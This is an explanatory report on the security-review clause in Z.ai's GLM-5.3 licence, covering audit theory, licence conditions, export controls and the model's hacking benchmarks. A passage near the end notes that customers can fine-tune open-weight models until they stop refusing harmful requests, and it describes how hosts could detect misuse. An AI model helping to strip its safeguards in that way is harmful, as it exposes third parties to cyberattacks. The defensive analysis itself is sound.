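# Who audits the auditor: AI developers' security reviews of competitors that use their models commercially

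## Open models, the companies that host them, and kinds of audit

The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the AI language model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anyone can download it, but the largest cloud companies must pass a security review before they can sell access to it. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. Z.ai also sells access to the model, so these cloud companies need a competitor to declare them secure.

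Before AI, browser makers, sports federations and professional bodies already had similar power to approve companies or people whose business affected their own. Such a reviewer may understand the product better than anyone else, but may also gain from a particular result. Whether anyone should accept a review on those terms, and what could replace it, depends on how companies distribute and sell AI models, and on a few distinctions that auditors make.

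### Weights and licences

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers gradually until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they determine how it responds to what a user types. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them, according to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires a server with several specialised chips. The same page shows about 410,000 downloads in one month.

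A model whose weights anyone can download is "open-weight", a narrower term than "open source". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that it makes little sense to call an AI system simply open or closed, because it consists of separate components: computing power, training data, source code, weights, the standing instructions that steer a model, the records of its operation, and the people who build it. A developer can release one of these and keep the rest. Publishing weights does not supply computing power, so most people who want to use a large open-weight model still have to rent computing power from someone who owns the machines.

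Once a company has its own copy of the weights, the developer cannot switch that copy off or see what the company does with it. The developer's remaining control is the licence that comes with the files. Some developers use standard software licences such as MIT, which permits nearly any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the copies. Others write their own. According to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley for companies that want to use such models, these custom licences may limit commercial use or volume, ban certain applications, or require companies to display the developer's name. Some also ban using the model or its outputs to build a competing one. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* gives the well-known example of Meta's Llama licence, which restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users. Restrictions of some sort are common. TechTarget also reports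 a survey of 68 models by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk. He found in May 2026 that none of the 40 models that were not closed qualified as open source AI. Half of the 40 counted as "open weights" and half as "weights available", a category in which a licence may restrict use.

A company can comply with most of these terms by itself. A lawyer can count the users, or check that the developer's name appears where it should. Under a few licences, though, a company can't use the model until the developer has also acted. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) points out that the licence of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, requires companies that sell access to it to sign a commercial agreement with the developer. The GLM-5.3 licence is similar because it requires a security review. *GLM-5.3*, an account of the release by the Italian IT firm noze, says the licence follows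 MIT almost word for word apart from this review, which it calls a discretionary authorisation. A company cannot tell from reading the licence whether it will pass.

It is uncertain how firmly these licences bind. A copyright licence gives permission to do what copyright law would otherwise forbid, and weights may fall outside copyright altogether. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data at that point". If courts agreed, a developer would have to rely on some other right or on contract. A contract binds only those who have agreed to it, and a company that got its copy from a third party could argue that it never did. The licence can still have considerable force with large cloud companies, which are unlikely to build a product on that argument. They have lawyers to satisfy and corporate customers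 who ask about licences, and they will probably want the developer's next model.

### How hosts and developers compete

A host is a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the host's machines produce the answer, and the customer pays by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Cooley's guide lists the tasks that a company takes on when it runs an open-weight model itself, including controlling access, maintaining the machines, monitoring use, safeguarding against inappropriate content and fixing security weaknesses. A host does much of this work for the customer, who in return has to trust it with prompts and data.

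Z.ai faced little competition from other hosts for about a week after releasing the model. OpenRouter's marketplace page *Z.ai* gives the release date as 18 August 2026, and Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, according to noze. Other companies could then offer the same model without having paid to train it. *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, by Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI services, compares 24 providers. OpenRouter routes customers' requests among such hosts, so buyers can easily switch between them.

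The hosts all start from the same weights, so they compete on price, speed, reliability and data handling. Artificial Analysis' summary page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a price of $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. Doubleword, an outside host, charges the same for immediate answers and half as much for customers who can wait up to 24 hours, according to its price list, *GLM 5.3*. A programming job in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $3.68 at the full price or $1.84 at the half price. Artificial Analysis found wider gaps when it ran its own test tasks through the providers. The cheapest cost $0.45 a task and the next two cost $2.22. One of those two is labelled FP4, which means that the host has compressed each weight to four bits. This saves memory and money but can reduce accuracy somewhat, so the hosts do not all sell exactly the same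 model.

The largest cloud companies also have an advantage over the developer because they already have the customers. A bank that keeps its data with Amazon Web Services (AWS) has already negotiated terms and pays one monthly bill, so it will find it easier to add a model to that bill than to open an account with a company in Beijing. The developer earns nothing from that sale under a licence such as MIT. In March 2026, AWS began selling an earlier Z.ai model through Bedrock, its service for access to models (*Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Z.ai was still using the MIT licence then, according to Brand and Lambert, so AWS did not have to ask permission or pay.

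AWS added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock on 6 October 2026 and shares the revenue with Z.ai based on usage, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The technology news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*, adds that Z.ai has recently made similar arrangements with several other cloud companies outside China and with Alibaba's cloud service in China. A host that shares revenue is a partner as well as a rival. Its payments are pure gain for Z.ai when the customer would never have come to Z.ai directly, but otherwise they replace the profit on a direct sale, which may have been larger or smaller. Z.ai could therefore want one cloud company in the market and prefer to keep another out, for reasons unrelated to the security of either.

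### First-, second- and third-party audits

An audit checks what an organisation does against written requirements, which auditors call criteria. Auditors classify audits by who does the checking. Suppose a bakery supplies bread to a supermarket. If the bakery's own manager inspects it against a checklist, that is a first-party audit. If the supermarket sends one of its staff to do it, the audit is second-party, because the supermarket does business with the bakery and has an interest in the result. If an independent body inspects the bakery and issues a certificate, the audit is third-party. ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing management systems, uses much the same categories.

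The GLM-5.3 review is second-party. Z.ai licenses the model to the host, competes with the host for customers and may take a share of the host's revenue, so it is neither the company under examination nor an independent body. Hiring outside experts would not change this, because under the ISO guideline an audit conducted on behalf of the interested company is still second-party. The experts would report to Z.ai, which would still make the decision. The review would become third-party only if a body that gained nothing from either outcome did the work and reached the verdict. Even third-party auditors usually have some interest in the outcome, since the company they examine often pays them.

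Second-party audits are common in business, and many work well, usually because the auditor benefits from an accurate result. A supermarket that passes a dirty bakery sells bad bread to its own shoppers, and one that fails a clean bakery loses a good supplier. Z.ai would share that motive only in part. A scandal at a careless host could damage the model's reputation, but Z.ai also competes with the hosts, so it could keep some customers by failing a secure one. It could also collect a share of revenue by passing an insecure one.

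### The five jobs in a review

A review involves several jobs that different people can do, so "Who reviews?" is too coarse a question. Somebody writes the criteria, somebody examines the company, and somebody decides, based on that examination, whether it passes. If the company objects, somebody has to hear the appeal. Somebody may also check whether the reviewer examines competently and treats like cases alike.

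England's food hygiene rating scheme, whose ratings hang in restaurant and bakery windows, divides the jobs among several parties. The Food Standards Agency, a government department, sets out how to score a business on its food handling, the condition of its premises and its management of food safety. An officer from the local council visits and gives a rating from 0 to 5. A baker who thinks the rating is wrong can appeal to the council, which must give the appeal to someone other than that officer. The Agency audits the councils. Having the same officer examine the business and decide its rating saves money and causes little trouble, because others do the remaining jobs.

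Each job gives a reviewer with a stake in the outcome a different opportunity. Whoever writes the criteria can include a requirement that is expensive for rivals and has little to do with security. An examiner learns things that a company would normally hide from a competitor, such as its network layout or spare capacity, and keeps that knowledge whatever the verdict. Whoever makes the decision can delay it. Bedrock added GLM 5 in March 2026 and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by August, so a wait of four or five months could use up most of the time in which a model is worth selling. An appeal to someone outside the reviewing company can correct a bad verdict, though perhaps too late to help. Regular checks on the reviewer can reveal patterns that no single appeal would, such as direct rivals waiting longer than everyone else.

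Under the GLM-5.3 licence, Z.ai holds the first three jobs, and the review clause does not assign the last two to anyone. The comparison with other approval schemes, in AI and outside it, is based on who does each of the five jobs.

### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy concerns the reasons those under review have to accept the reviewer's authority. A baker who gets a score of 2 from the council officer won't like it, but will usually accept that the officer was entitled to give it, because the law provides for the visit, the standard is public and the same for every kitchen in town, and the officer owns none of them. If the owner of a rival bakery used the same checklist and gave the same score, it might be correct, but the baker would still have no good reason to display it in the window.

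A reviewer's legitimacy can come from several sources, and having one does not guarantee the others. Z.ai can claim expertise, since it built GLM-5.3 and knows what the model can do. It can also claim consent, because nobody has to use the model and a company that does so accepts the licence. That consent means less when there are fewer alternatives. A host with twenty comparable models to choose from has agreed to the review more fully than one whose customers insist on GLM-5.3. Z.ai is not impartial, though, and neither its expertise nor the hosts' consent changes that.

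A reviewer is accountable if someone can make it give reasons for its decisions and impose some consequence if the reasons are bad. Rental deposits are an example. At the end of a tenancy, the landlord decides how much to deduct for damage and keeps whatever is deducted. In England, most private landlords must protect the deposit through an approved scheme, and a tenant who disputes a deduction can normally have the scheme's adjudicator decide the matter free of charge. The landlord still has a financial interest in the outcome, but must produce evidence, such as photographs or a move-in inventory, and loses the claim without it.

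A respected expert whom nobody can overrule has legitimacy without accountability. The landlord is closer to the reverse case. Few tenants trust landlords to assess damage to their own property impartially, but the system is tolerable because someone else can reverse the deduction. Accountability is the more promising route for a reviewer that competes with the companies it reviews. Z.ai will remain a competitor as long as it sells access to its own model, but it could agree to let someone else hear appeals.

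## The GLM-5.3 licence and its security review

### From launch to Bedrock

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026, Xu Wei reported for the news service Yicai in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* (2026). OpenRouter gives the date as 18 August, which is probably when the model reached that marketplace. Z.ai initially held back the weights to allow two more weeks for safety evaluations and security hardening, eWeek reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

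The company was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Z.ai had kept the base model of GLM-5.2, its June release, and improved it only by post-training, the stage that trains a text-predicting model for particular kinds of work. This made it better at both coding and hacking. On its page for the model, Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". One of its measures is ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks on exploiting software flaws. Under the shorter of two time limits, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of them, against 29 for GLM-5.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 216, but that model is not available to download. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects during a research collaboration, according to *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), a guide by the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs.

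Z.ai almost certainly released the weights on 25 August, the date noze gives, because Hugging Face's record of the model's files shows that Z.ai created the repository that morning. Some accounts give 28 August, which was Z.ai's target, two weeks after the launch.

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. That is a fair description of the delay, since anyone could download the weights without registering once it ended. Only the licence review continued, and it applies only to some very large companies.

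Z.ai released the licence text with the weights. It had not included the text in the announcement, according to noze. A cloud company preparing to sell GLM-5.3 on the old MIT terms may have learned of the review on the day it could first download the files. The change fits a wider pattern that Brand and Lambert describe. Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, in 2026, while the leading Chinese developers became more restrictive. MiniMax, for instance, requires companies above a revenue threshold to have an agreement with it to use its M3 model, and it prohibits some uses altogether.

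The new terms, including the security review, do not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released on 26 August. Flash has the plain MIT licence, according to noze, DeepLearning.AI and IntuitionLabs, so a cloud company of any size can host it without asking Z.ai. Flash is also a reasonable substitute for the full model. Z.ai reports that Flash scores 63.4 on DeepSWE, a programming test, compared with 66.9 for the full model, and its list price for Flash is about a ninth as high.

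AWS began selling the full model through Bedrock at the start of October, about six weeks after Z.ai published the weights. There is no public evidence that Z.ai carried out a security review of AWS first, though AWS may have passed one that neither company announced. Z.ai could also have waived the review or replaced the public licence with a private contract, as a licensor can for any customer. The two companies share revenue, which suggests a contract of some kind, because the review clause does not provide for payment. If there was a review, it was quick by the standards of corporate security work. Six weeks is still a long time in this market, where Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

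### The two conditions

A company must pass the review if it meets two tests, one about its business and the other about its size.

To meet the first condition, the company "or any of its affiliates" must operate a Model as a Service business. The licence defines this as giving third parties access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Inference means running a model to get answers, and fine-tuning means training it further, often on a customer's own examples. Bedrock fits this definition because its customers write their prompts and choose their settings.

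The definition has two exclusions, according to noze. The first covers products in which the model works only inside specific features or "harnesses", the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools. A bank's app that summarises a customer's spending each month would be excluded, because the customer can't use the model for anything else. The second covers companies that only pass requests on to someone else's machines, as OpenRouter does. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. It is a finished product for end users, but they can type whatever they like into it, which looks a lot like control over the inputs.

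The business does not have to involve GLM-5.3, so a company that sells access only to its own models can meet the first condition. This includes established rivals of Z.ai that have never hosted a Z.ai model, if they are large enough.

A company meets the size test if it and its affiliates have aggregate revenue of more than $10 billion "over any consecutive 12 months". All revenue counts, even from groceries or advertising, and the 12 months need not match a financial year. For example, a group that usually takes in $2.4 billion a quarter, or $9.6 billion a year, would exceed the threshold after a single $3 billion quarter, which would bring its four-quarter total to $10.2 billion. On a literal reading, it would stay covered permanently even if its sales then fell back, because there would still be a 12-month period in which it exceeded the threshold. A court might well prefer a narrower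 reading, in which only the most recent 12 months count.

### Affiliates and 关联方

Both tests depend on who counts as an affiliate, and the licence does not define the word. Brand and Lambert criticise this omission because it creates uncertainty for companies that might adopt the model. English-language contracts usually define affiliates by control, so a parent company and its subsidiaries are affiliates of one another, but an investor with a small stake is not.

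Z.ai published the licence in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version uses the term 关联方, usually translated as "related party". Chinese law defines this term, as Brand and Lambert point out, but the definition varies with the field of law. Under China's accounting standards, companies are related if one controls the other, shares control of it, or has "significant influence" over it, meaning the power to take part in its financial and operating decisions without controlling them. Accountants generally presume that a 20 per cent holding gives such influence, but a smaller holding can be enough if the investor has a board seat or similar role. The Chinese text may therefore cover more companies than the English one. The MIT licence has no clause on which language prevails or which country's law applies, and noze mentions no such addition, so it isn't clear how a court would settle a conflict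 between the two versions.

The choice of test matters for the French developer Mistral. It sells access to its models, so it meets the first condition, but its own revenue is far below $10 billion. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, bought a stake of about 11 per cent in Mistral and took a seat on its strategic committee. ASML's revenue is about €30 billion a year. Under a control test, the two companies are not affiliates and Mistral can use GLM-5.3 freely. Under a significant-influence test, Z.ai could argue that the committee seat makes them affiliates, in which case both would need to pass the review. ASML sells no access to models, but it would have an affiliate that does, so it would need Z.ai's permission before its engineers used GLM-5.3 to write software for its machines.

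Four examples show how the conditions combine. The revenue figures are approximate, but no company is close enough to the threshold for that to matter.

| Company | Sells access to models? | Annual group revenue | Must it pass the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, through Bedrock | About $700 billion | Yes |
| Cloudflare | Yes, through Workers AI | About $2 billion | No |
| Costco | No | More than $250 billion | No |
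| Mistral | Yes | Far below $10 billion alone; above it with ASML | Only if ASML counts as an affiliate |

IntuitionLabs reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, already lists GLM-5.3 at the same price as Z.ai. Cloudflare's revenue could quadruple and still be below the licence's threshold. Costco, a warehouse retailer, far exceeds that threshold, but it can put GLM-5.3 into its shopping app as long as neither it nor an affiliate sells access to models. If Costco began renting models to its suppliers and let them control the prompts, it would be in the same position as Amazon.

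Many specialist hosts have large technology companies among their investors. Nvidia, for example, holds stakes in several. Such a host can take legal advice on what "affiliates" means and accept some risk, or it can ask Z.ai, but asking would reveal its ownership and plans to a competitor.

### A ban on all commercial use

A company that meets both conditions must pass the review before it uses the model or its derivative works "for any commercial purpose", which includes internal uses as well as hosting. Amazon would have to pass before using GLM-5.3 to answer shoppers' questions or plan deliveries, even if it never offered the model to Bedrock customers. The exclusion for embedded features would not exempt Amazon, because it only narrows the definition of a Model as a Service business, and Amazon already has one. Costco could therefore add a GLM-5.3 shopping assistant to its app without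 a review, while Amazon would need Z.ai's approval to do the same.

The ban extends to derivative works, so a covered company can't avoid the review by downloading a version that somebody else has compressed or fine-tuned. Hugging Face has 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, according to Z.ai's page for the model.

The clause also requires the company to pass the review "before" it uses the model, which is a problem for a company that becomes covered later. A small host might lawfully sell GLM-5.3 to hundreds of customers and then be bought by a company with $50 billion in revenue. On the day the sale closes, the host meets both conditions and has not passed. Read strictly, the clause would require the host to cut off its customers until Z.ai had finished the review. A careful buyer would seek Z.ai's approval before closing the deal, which would mean telling a competitor about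 it.

The ban doesn't cover purely academic research, but the clause doesn't define "commercial". A cloud company normally runs a model for some weeks before offering it for sale, to measure its speed and set a price. Those tests serve a commercial purpose in the ordinary sense. Z.ai presumably doesn't mean to forbid them, since it could hardly examine how a company would run GLM-5.3 if the company had never run it.

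### The Kimi K3 licence

Z.ai probably adapted the clause from the licence for Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. The two clauses use almost the same sentences, including the definition of Model as a Service, the two exclusions, the reference to affiliates and the ban on "any commercial purpose". Kimi K3 came out first, since Z.ai included it in the test results it published with GLM-5.3. Z.ai's version has a higher revenue threshold and requires a review instead of an agreement.

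| Term | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Business covered | Model as a Service, by the company or an affiliate | The same |
| Revenue threshold, over any 12 months | $20 million | $10 billion |
| What the company must do | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot | Pass Z.ai's security review |
| Use inside the company | Exempt | No exemption in the clause |
| Duty to display the model's name | For very large products | None reported |

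Moonshot's threshold is 500 times lower than Z.ai's, so its clause covers specialist hosts with modest businesses as well as the largest cloud companies. The clause has an obvious commercial purpose, since a host that does well from Kimi K3 has to negotiate with Moonshot and will probably have to pay. Z.ai lets all but the largest hosts sell GLM-5.3 without paying a fee.

For a company above both thresholds, it is harder to say which licence is stricter. Moonshot's licence lets it refuse an agreement for any reason or ask any price, while Z.ai has at least committed to determining the scope and method of its review "reasonably". But a company that fails Z.ai's review may have to explain the result to customers who have trusted it with their data. Those customers will care little if it can't agree a price with Moonshot.

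The licences also treat internal use differently. Moonshot exempts any use that does not make the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to third parties. Amazon's programmers could therefore use Kimi K3 to look for errors in the company's accounting software without an agreement. The GLM-5.3 clause has no such exemption, and neither noze nor IntuitionLabs mentions one elsewhere in the licence. The only sign of one is in 0dev's *Zhipu AI Open-Sources GLM-5.3 Weights for Coding and Cybersecurity*, a brief news summary that describes the review as applying only to companies that use the model for external services. That may reflect a real provision or a loose paraphrase, so a covered company would be unwise to rely on an exemption without written confirmation from Z.ai. If there is no exemption, the ban also covers internal work that does not compete with Z.ai's hosting.

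Moonshot's second exemption covers anyone who uses Kimi K3 through its official products or through hosts it has certified, so a large company can avoid negotiating by buying from one of these sellers. A company covered by the GLM-5.3 licence would have to argue that the restriction doesn't apply to hosted use. The licence restricts use of "the Software", which noze describes as the weights, parameters, configuration files and code. A company that sends prompts to Cloudflare and gets answers back never handles any of these, so it can plausibly claim that Cloudflare is the one using the Software. A company that buys access from Z.ai itself would hardly need this argument, because Z.ai is selling the use that it would be restricting.

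### "Reasonably determined by Z.AI"

Under the clause's last sentence, the scope and method of the review "shall be reasonably determined by Z.AI". The scope is what Z.ai examines, such as the host's data centres or its abuse procedures. The method is how Z.ai examines it, such as by questionnaire, inspection or trying to break in. Neither term obviously includes the standard a company has to meet. Z.ai could therefore choose a reasonable scope and method and still fail a company for falling short of a level of security that nobody achieves. The company could argue that "reasonably" must also apply to the verdict, because otherwise the word would give it very little protection. The word's legal effect depends on which law a court applies.

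The word "security" is not much clearer. A review of a host's security would normally examine how well the host protects its computers and its customers' data. A developer that has shared secret weights with a partner also wants to know whether they could be stolen, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. Given the reason for the two-week delay, Z.ai may care more about whether the host notices when customers use the model to attack other people's systems. Reviewing that would require different evidence and different experts. The usual Chinese word for security, 安全, also means safety, and 0dev calls the requirement a "safety review" in its English summary. A host can't tell from the clause whether to prepare its firewall records or its policy on customers who use the model for hacking.

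The clause has no address for applications and no list of documents to send. There is a form for organisations that want to work with Z.ai on cybersecurity, which somebody has reproduced on Hugging Face as a demonstration titled *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*. It invites organisations in AI, research and technology to explore collaboration, but has no stated connection with the licence. A cloud company that decided to apply anyway would probably write to whichever Z.ai employee it already knew.

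Z.ai would then ask for information. The clause does not require Z.ai to keep the answers confidential, or even to withhold them from the staff who set its prices and sell its own service. A large company would insist on a separate confidentiality agreement, and Z.ai could decline to start the review until the two sides had settled the agreement's terms. The clause also has no rule on who pays for the review. Z.ai could have outside specialists test the company's systems for a month and bill the company, which could object only that the method was unreasonable.

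The licence sets no deadline for a decision and does not treat silence as approval. Commercial use remains banned in the meantime, so a reviewer that would rather not have a competitor in the market can delay instead of refusing. Delay is more convenient because a refusal invites questions about the reasons, while a slow reviewer can always say it is still working through the documents.

Z.ai doesn't have to give reasons for its verdict. The clause gives a company that fails no right to appeal, or to fix the problem and reapply, though the company can still ask. Z.ai doesn't have to publish its decisions either, so the company can't check whether a rival with the same weakness passed. A public list of failures would tell attackers where to look, but Z.ai could avoid most of that risk by publishing only its criteria and the names of the companies that passed.

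It is also unclear how long a pass lasts. The clause sets no expiry date and gives Z.ai no express right to repeat the review. This benefits the company, which could pass once and then dismiss its whole security team without breaching this condition, but it makes the result less useful to anyone who relies on it. The company may need a new review for the next model, because each model has its own licence. If Z.ai kept the clause and continued to release a major model about every two months, a covered company could face several reviews a year.

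Private contracts could fill all of these gaps, and Z.ai may well have answers for companies that apply. But it would answer each company separately, and its answers could differ.

### The US Entity List

The review poses a further problem for American companies, because the US government restricts what they may send to Z.ai. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars companies from exporting American goods, software or technology to listed organisations without a government licence. The department said Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

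The export rules also cover unpublished technical information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company can export such information by sending an email or letting a visitor read a screen. The rules don't cover published information. An American company can therefore download GLM-5.3 without difficulty under the Entity List, because the files are public and go from Z.ai to the American company. In a security review, the American company sends information to Z.ai.

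A cloud company can probably send Z.ai some material safely, such as the security certificates it shows on its website. It would be much riskier to send design documents for its servers, the source code of the software that keeps customers apart, or the results of tests on its defences, and a thorough security review would rely heavily on this kind of material. The company could apply for an export licence, but the US government usually refuses applications to supply companies on the list. Sending the material without a licence would risk heavy fines and possibly prosecution.

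The Entity List does not forbid Americans to pay a listed company or sign a contract with it, but other rules could, as the newsletter Interconnected argues about Moonshot's licence. While American companies only downloaded Chinese models, the government had difficulty finding a transaction it could block. A required contract with Moonshot plainly provides one, and the Commerce Department could try to use its power to block technology transactions with foreign adversaries. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, the contract would be illegal. The same reasoning applies to Z.ai whenever a review or a revenue-sharing deal comes with a contract. AWS has accepted that risk, whether or not it handed over any information.

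The burden falls unevenly on Z.ai's competitors. Alibaba also sells access to models and has revenue far above $10 billion, so it meets the same two conditions as Amazon. But as a Chinese company, Alibaba can show Z.ai most of its technical documents without US government permission. Even if Z.ai applied identical criteria to both companies, Amazon would have more difficulty supplying the evidence.

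Z.ai could reduce the problem by accepting public certificates, or by letting an American auditing firm examine the company and report only whether it passed. The detailed evidence would then stay in the United States. Z.ai would have to trust the result without seeing that evidence, as a cloud company's customers do when they rely on an auditor's certificate.

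## Safety measure or commercial gate

A cloud company deciding whether to show Z.ai its security records will want to know why Z.ai is asking. Z.ai may want to stop careless hosts from selling a model that is good at hacking. It may also want some control over the largest companies' sales, and a share of the proceeds. The wording of the clause is consistent with both purposes, so the model's abilities, Z.ai's accounts and the list of companies the clause exempts are better evidence of Z.ai's motives.

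### GLM-5.3's hacking skills

The safety case starts with test results. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks built from real flaws in 188 software projects. In each task, the model must write an input that triggers a known flaw and makes the program fail, according to noze. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 reports a score of 84.5 per cent, or about 1,273 tasks, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. But GLM-5.2 had already scored 77.2, and Kimi K3, which anyone can also download, 80.0, so on this test alone GLM-5.3 added little to what attackers could already get.

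The change is much larger on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a flaw into an attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. noze describes 16 steps, from a simple crash to reading and writing the browser's memory and beyond. The worst outcome lets attackers run any code they like. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3, though Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 76. The scores measure average progress through the steps, so 54.4 doesn't mean that half the attacks succeeded. Kimi K3 never reached the worst outcome in tests by American and British government institutes, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

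Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself, but CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, independently evaluated GLM-5.2, the model Z.ai started from. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months before it. Z.ai also worked on these skills deliberately. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, though the skills then grew faster than it expected.

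The 2,436 vulnerabilities that Z.ai reports are harder to interpret. Some are in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. By 18 August Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the rest secret, as is usual while maintainers prepare fixes. The total overstates what GLM-5.3 can do alone. *不卷万亿参数* (吕, 2026) reports that Z.ai had been counting since GLM-5.2 and that more than ten outside security teams took part. One security firm, Clouditera, submitted 56 per cent of the findings, according to noze. The teams had removed duplicates and screened the findings initially, but many may still fail a full check. CyberGym's search for new flaws produced 759 crashes but only nine confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

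Even if only a few hundred of Z.ai's findings are real, they are a reason for caution. Secrecy protects users only until somebody else finds the same flaws, and anyone with GLM-5.3 can search the same projects. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such capabilities would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing closed model, so he isn't neutral either.

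### Why a large host matters

Developers have few ways to control an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily disable filters that run alongside the model and can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. A developer that offers a closed model only through its own service can check its customers, watch for misuse and cut off their access.

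A host can do the same for its own customers. When AWS sells GLM-5.3, every request passes through machines that AWS controls, which restores some of the oversight Z.ai gave up by publishing the weights. Z.ai therefore has a genuine reason to care whether AWS uses that oversight well. AWS can also serve many customers at once and run many copies of the model in parallel, which would help an attacker probe thousands of targets. Such attacks are already happening. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

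A review also has a downside for security, because defenders need hosts too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. A hospital that buys all its computing from one cloud company may have no practical way to use GLM-5.3 to check its software until that company passes the review.

### What a serious review would check

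A review aimed at misuse would look at how the host identifies its customers, because attackers and defenders often send the same prompts. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may both ask the model for a way into the hospital's servers. The host can tell them apart only if it knows who is asking and whether they have permission to test those servers. To check this, the reviewer could try to open an account with an invented company name and a prepaid card, then see how many requests it could send before the host questioned the account.

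The host also needs software that detects suspicious patterns, such as one account looking for ways into fifty unrelated companies. A reviewer could test this by mixing simulated attacks with ordinary requests, then counting how many attacks the host caught and how many honest security researchers it blocked. Many business customers choose a host because it promises not to read their prompts, so the reviewer would have to find out how the host detects misuse without breaking that promise.

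Investigators need logs after an attack to find out which account sent which requests and when. The reviewer would ask how long the host keeps its logs, who can read them and whether a customer can switch them off. It would also test the host's incident response with a drill. For example, it could report a fake attack at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measure how long the host took to suspend the account, preserve the logs and warn the target.

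Lastly, the reviewer would check that the host keeps the model's safeguards in place. This is hardest for hosts that offer fine-tuning, since a customer could upload a few thousand examples of harmful requests with helpful answers and get a model that no longer refuses such requests. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. A careful host would screen the training examples and test the new version before running it for the customer.

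None of these checks requires the host's prices, its spare capacity or its plans for new data centres. If Z.ai asked for them, that would suggest it had other uses for the review. Z.ai could also run the same checks on its own service and publish the results, to show hosts that it meets the standard it sets for them.

### Z.ai's commercial interest

Selling access to models is now Z.ai's main business. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that its platform and API sales came to 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026. That was 86.5 per cent of its revenue, up from 15.2 per cent a year earlier. An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests. The clause covers Z.ai's richest potential competitors in hosting, which are also the companies that could most easily afford to pay.

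Z.ai had recently seen how much business could go to other hosts. After it released GLM-5.2 in June, it had enough computing power for only about 10 per cent of the requests, and hosts running their own copies handled most of the rest. The MIT licence let them do this without paying Z.ai. *智谱分析师交流会* (李, 2026) reports the figure from Z.ai's meeting with financial analysts on 16 September.

The same account contains the most direct evidence for the commercial reading. It says Z.ai had earlier disclosed that cloud platforms with revenue above $10 billion need both a security review and commercial authorisation to use its most advanced models. The public clause mentions only the review. Z.ai also told the analysts that it had signed revenue-sharing agreements with several leading cloud companies, only 22 days after it published the weights. The account is a journalist's summary, and the two requirements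 could be separate steps run by different teams. But if Z.ai won't complete a review until the host has signed a commercial agreement, the review works as a way to obtain payment.

Huawei may be an exception. Its revenue is far above the threshold, and its cloud service already lists GLM-5.3, but *GLM-5.3上架Amazon 智谱打开海外收入分成通道* (财联社, 2026) reports only that Huawei and Z.ai intend to make a revenue-sharing deal. Z.ai apparently let Huawei start before they had agreed on payment. It may have done so because a host like Huawei can offer it something valuable other than a fee. Huawei makes the Ascend chips, on which GLM-5.3 can run, and Z.ai has been using more Chinese chips to serve its models.

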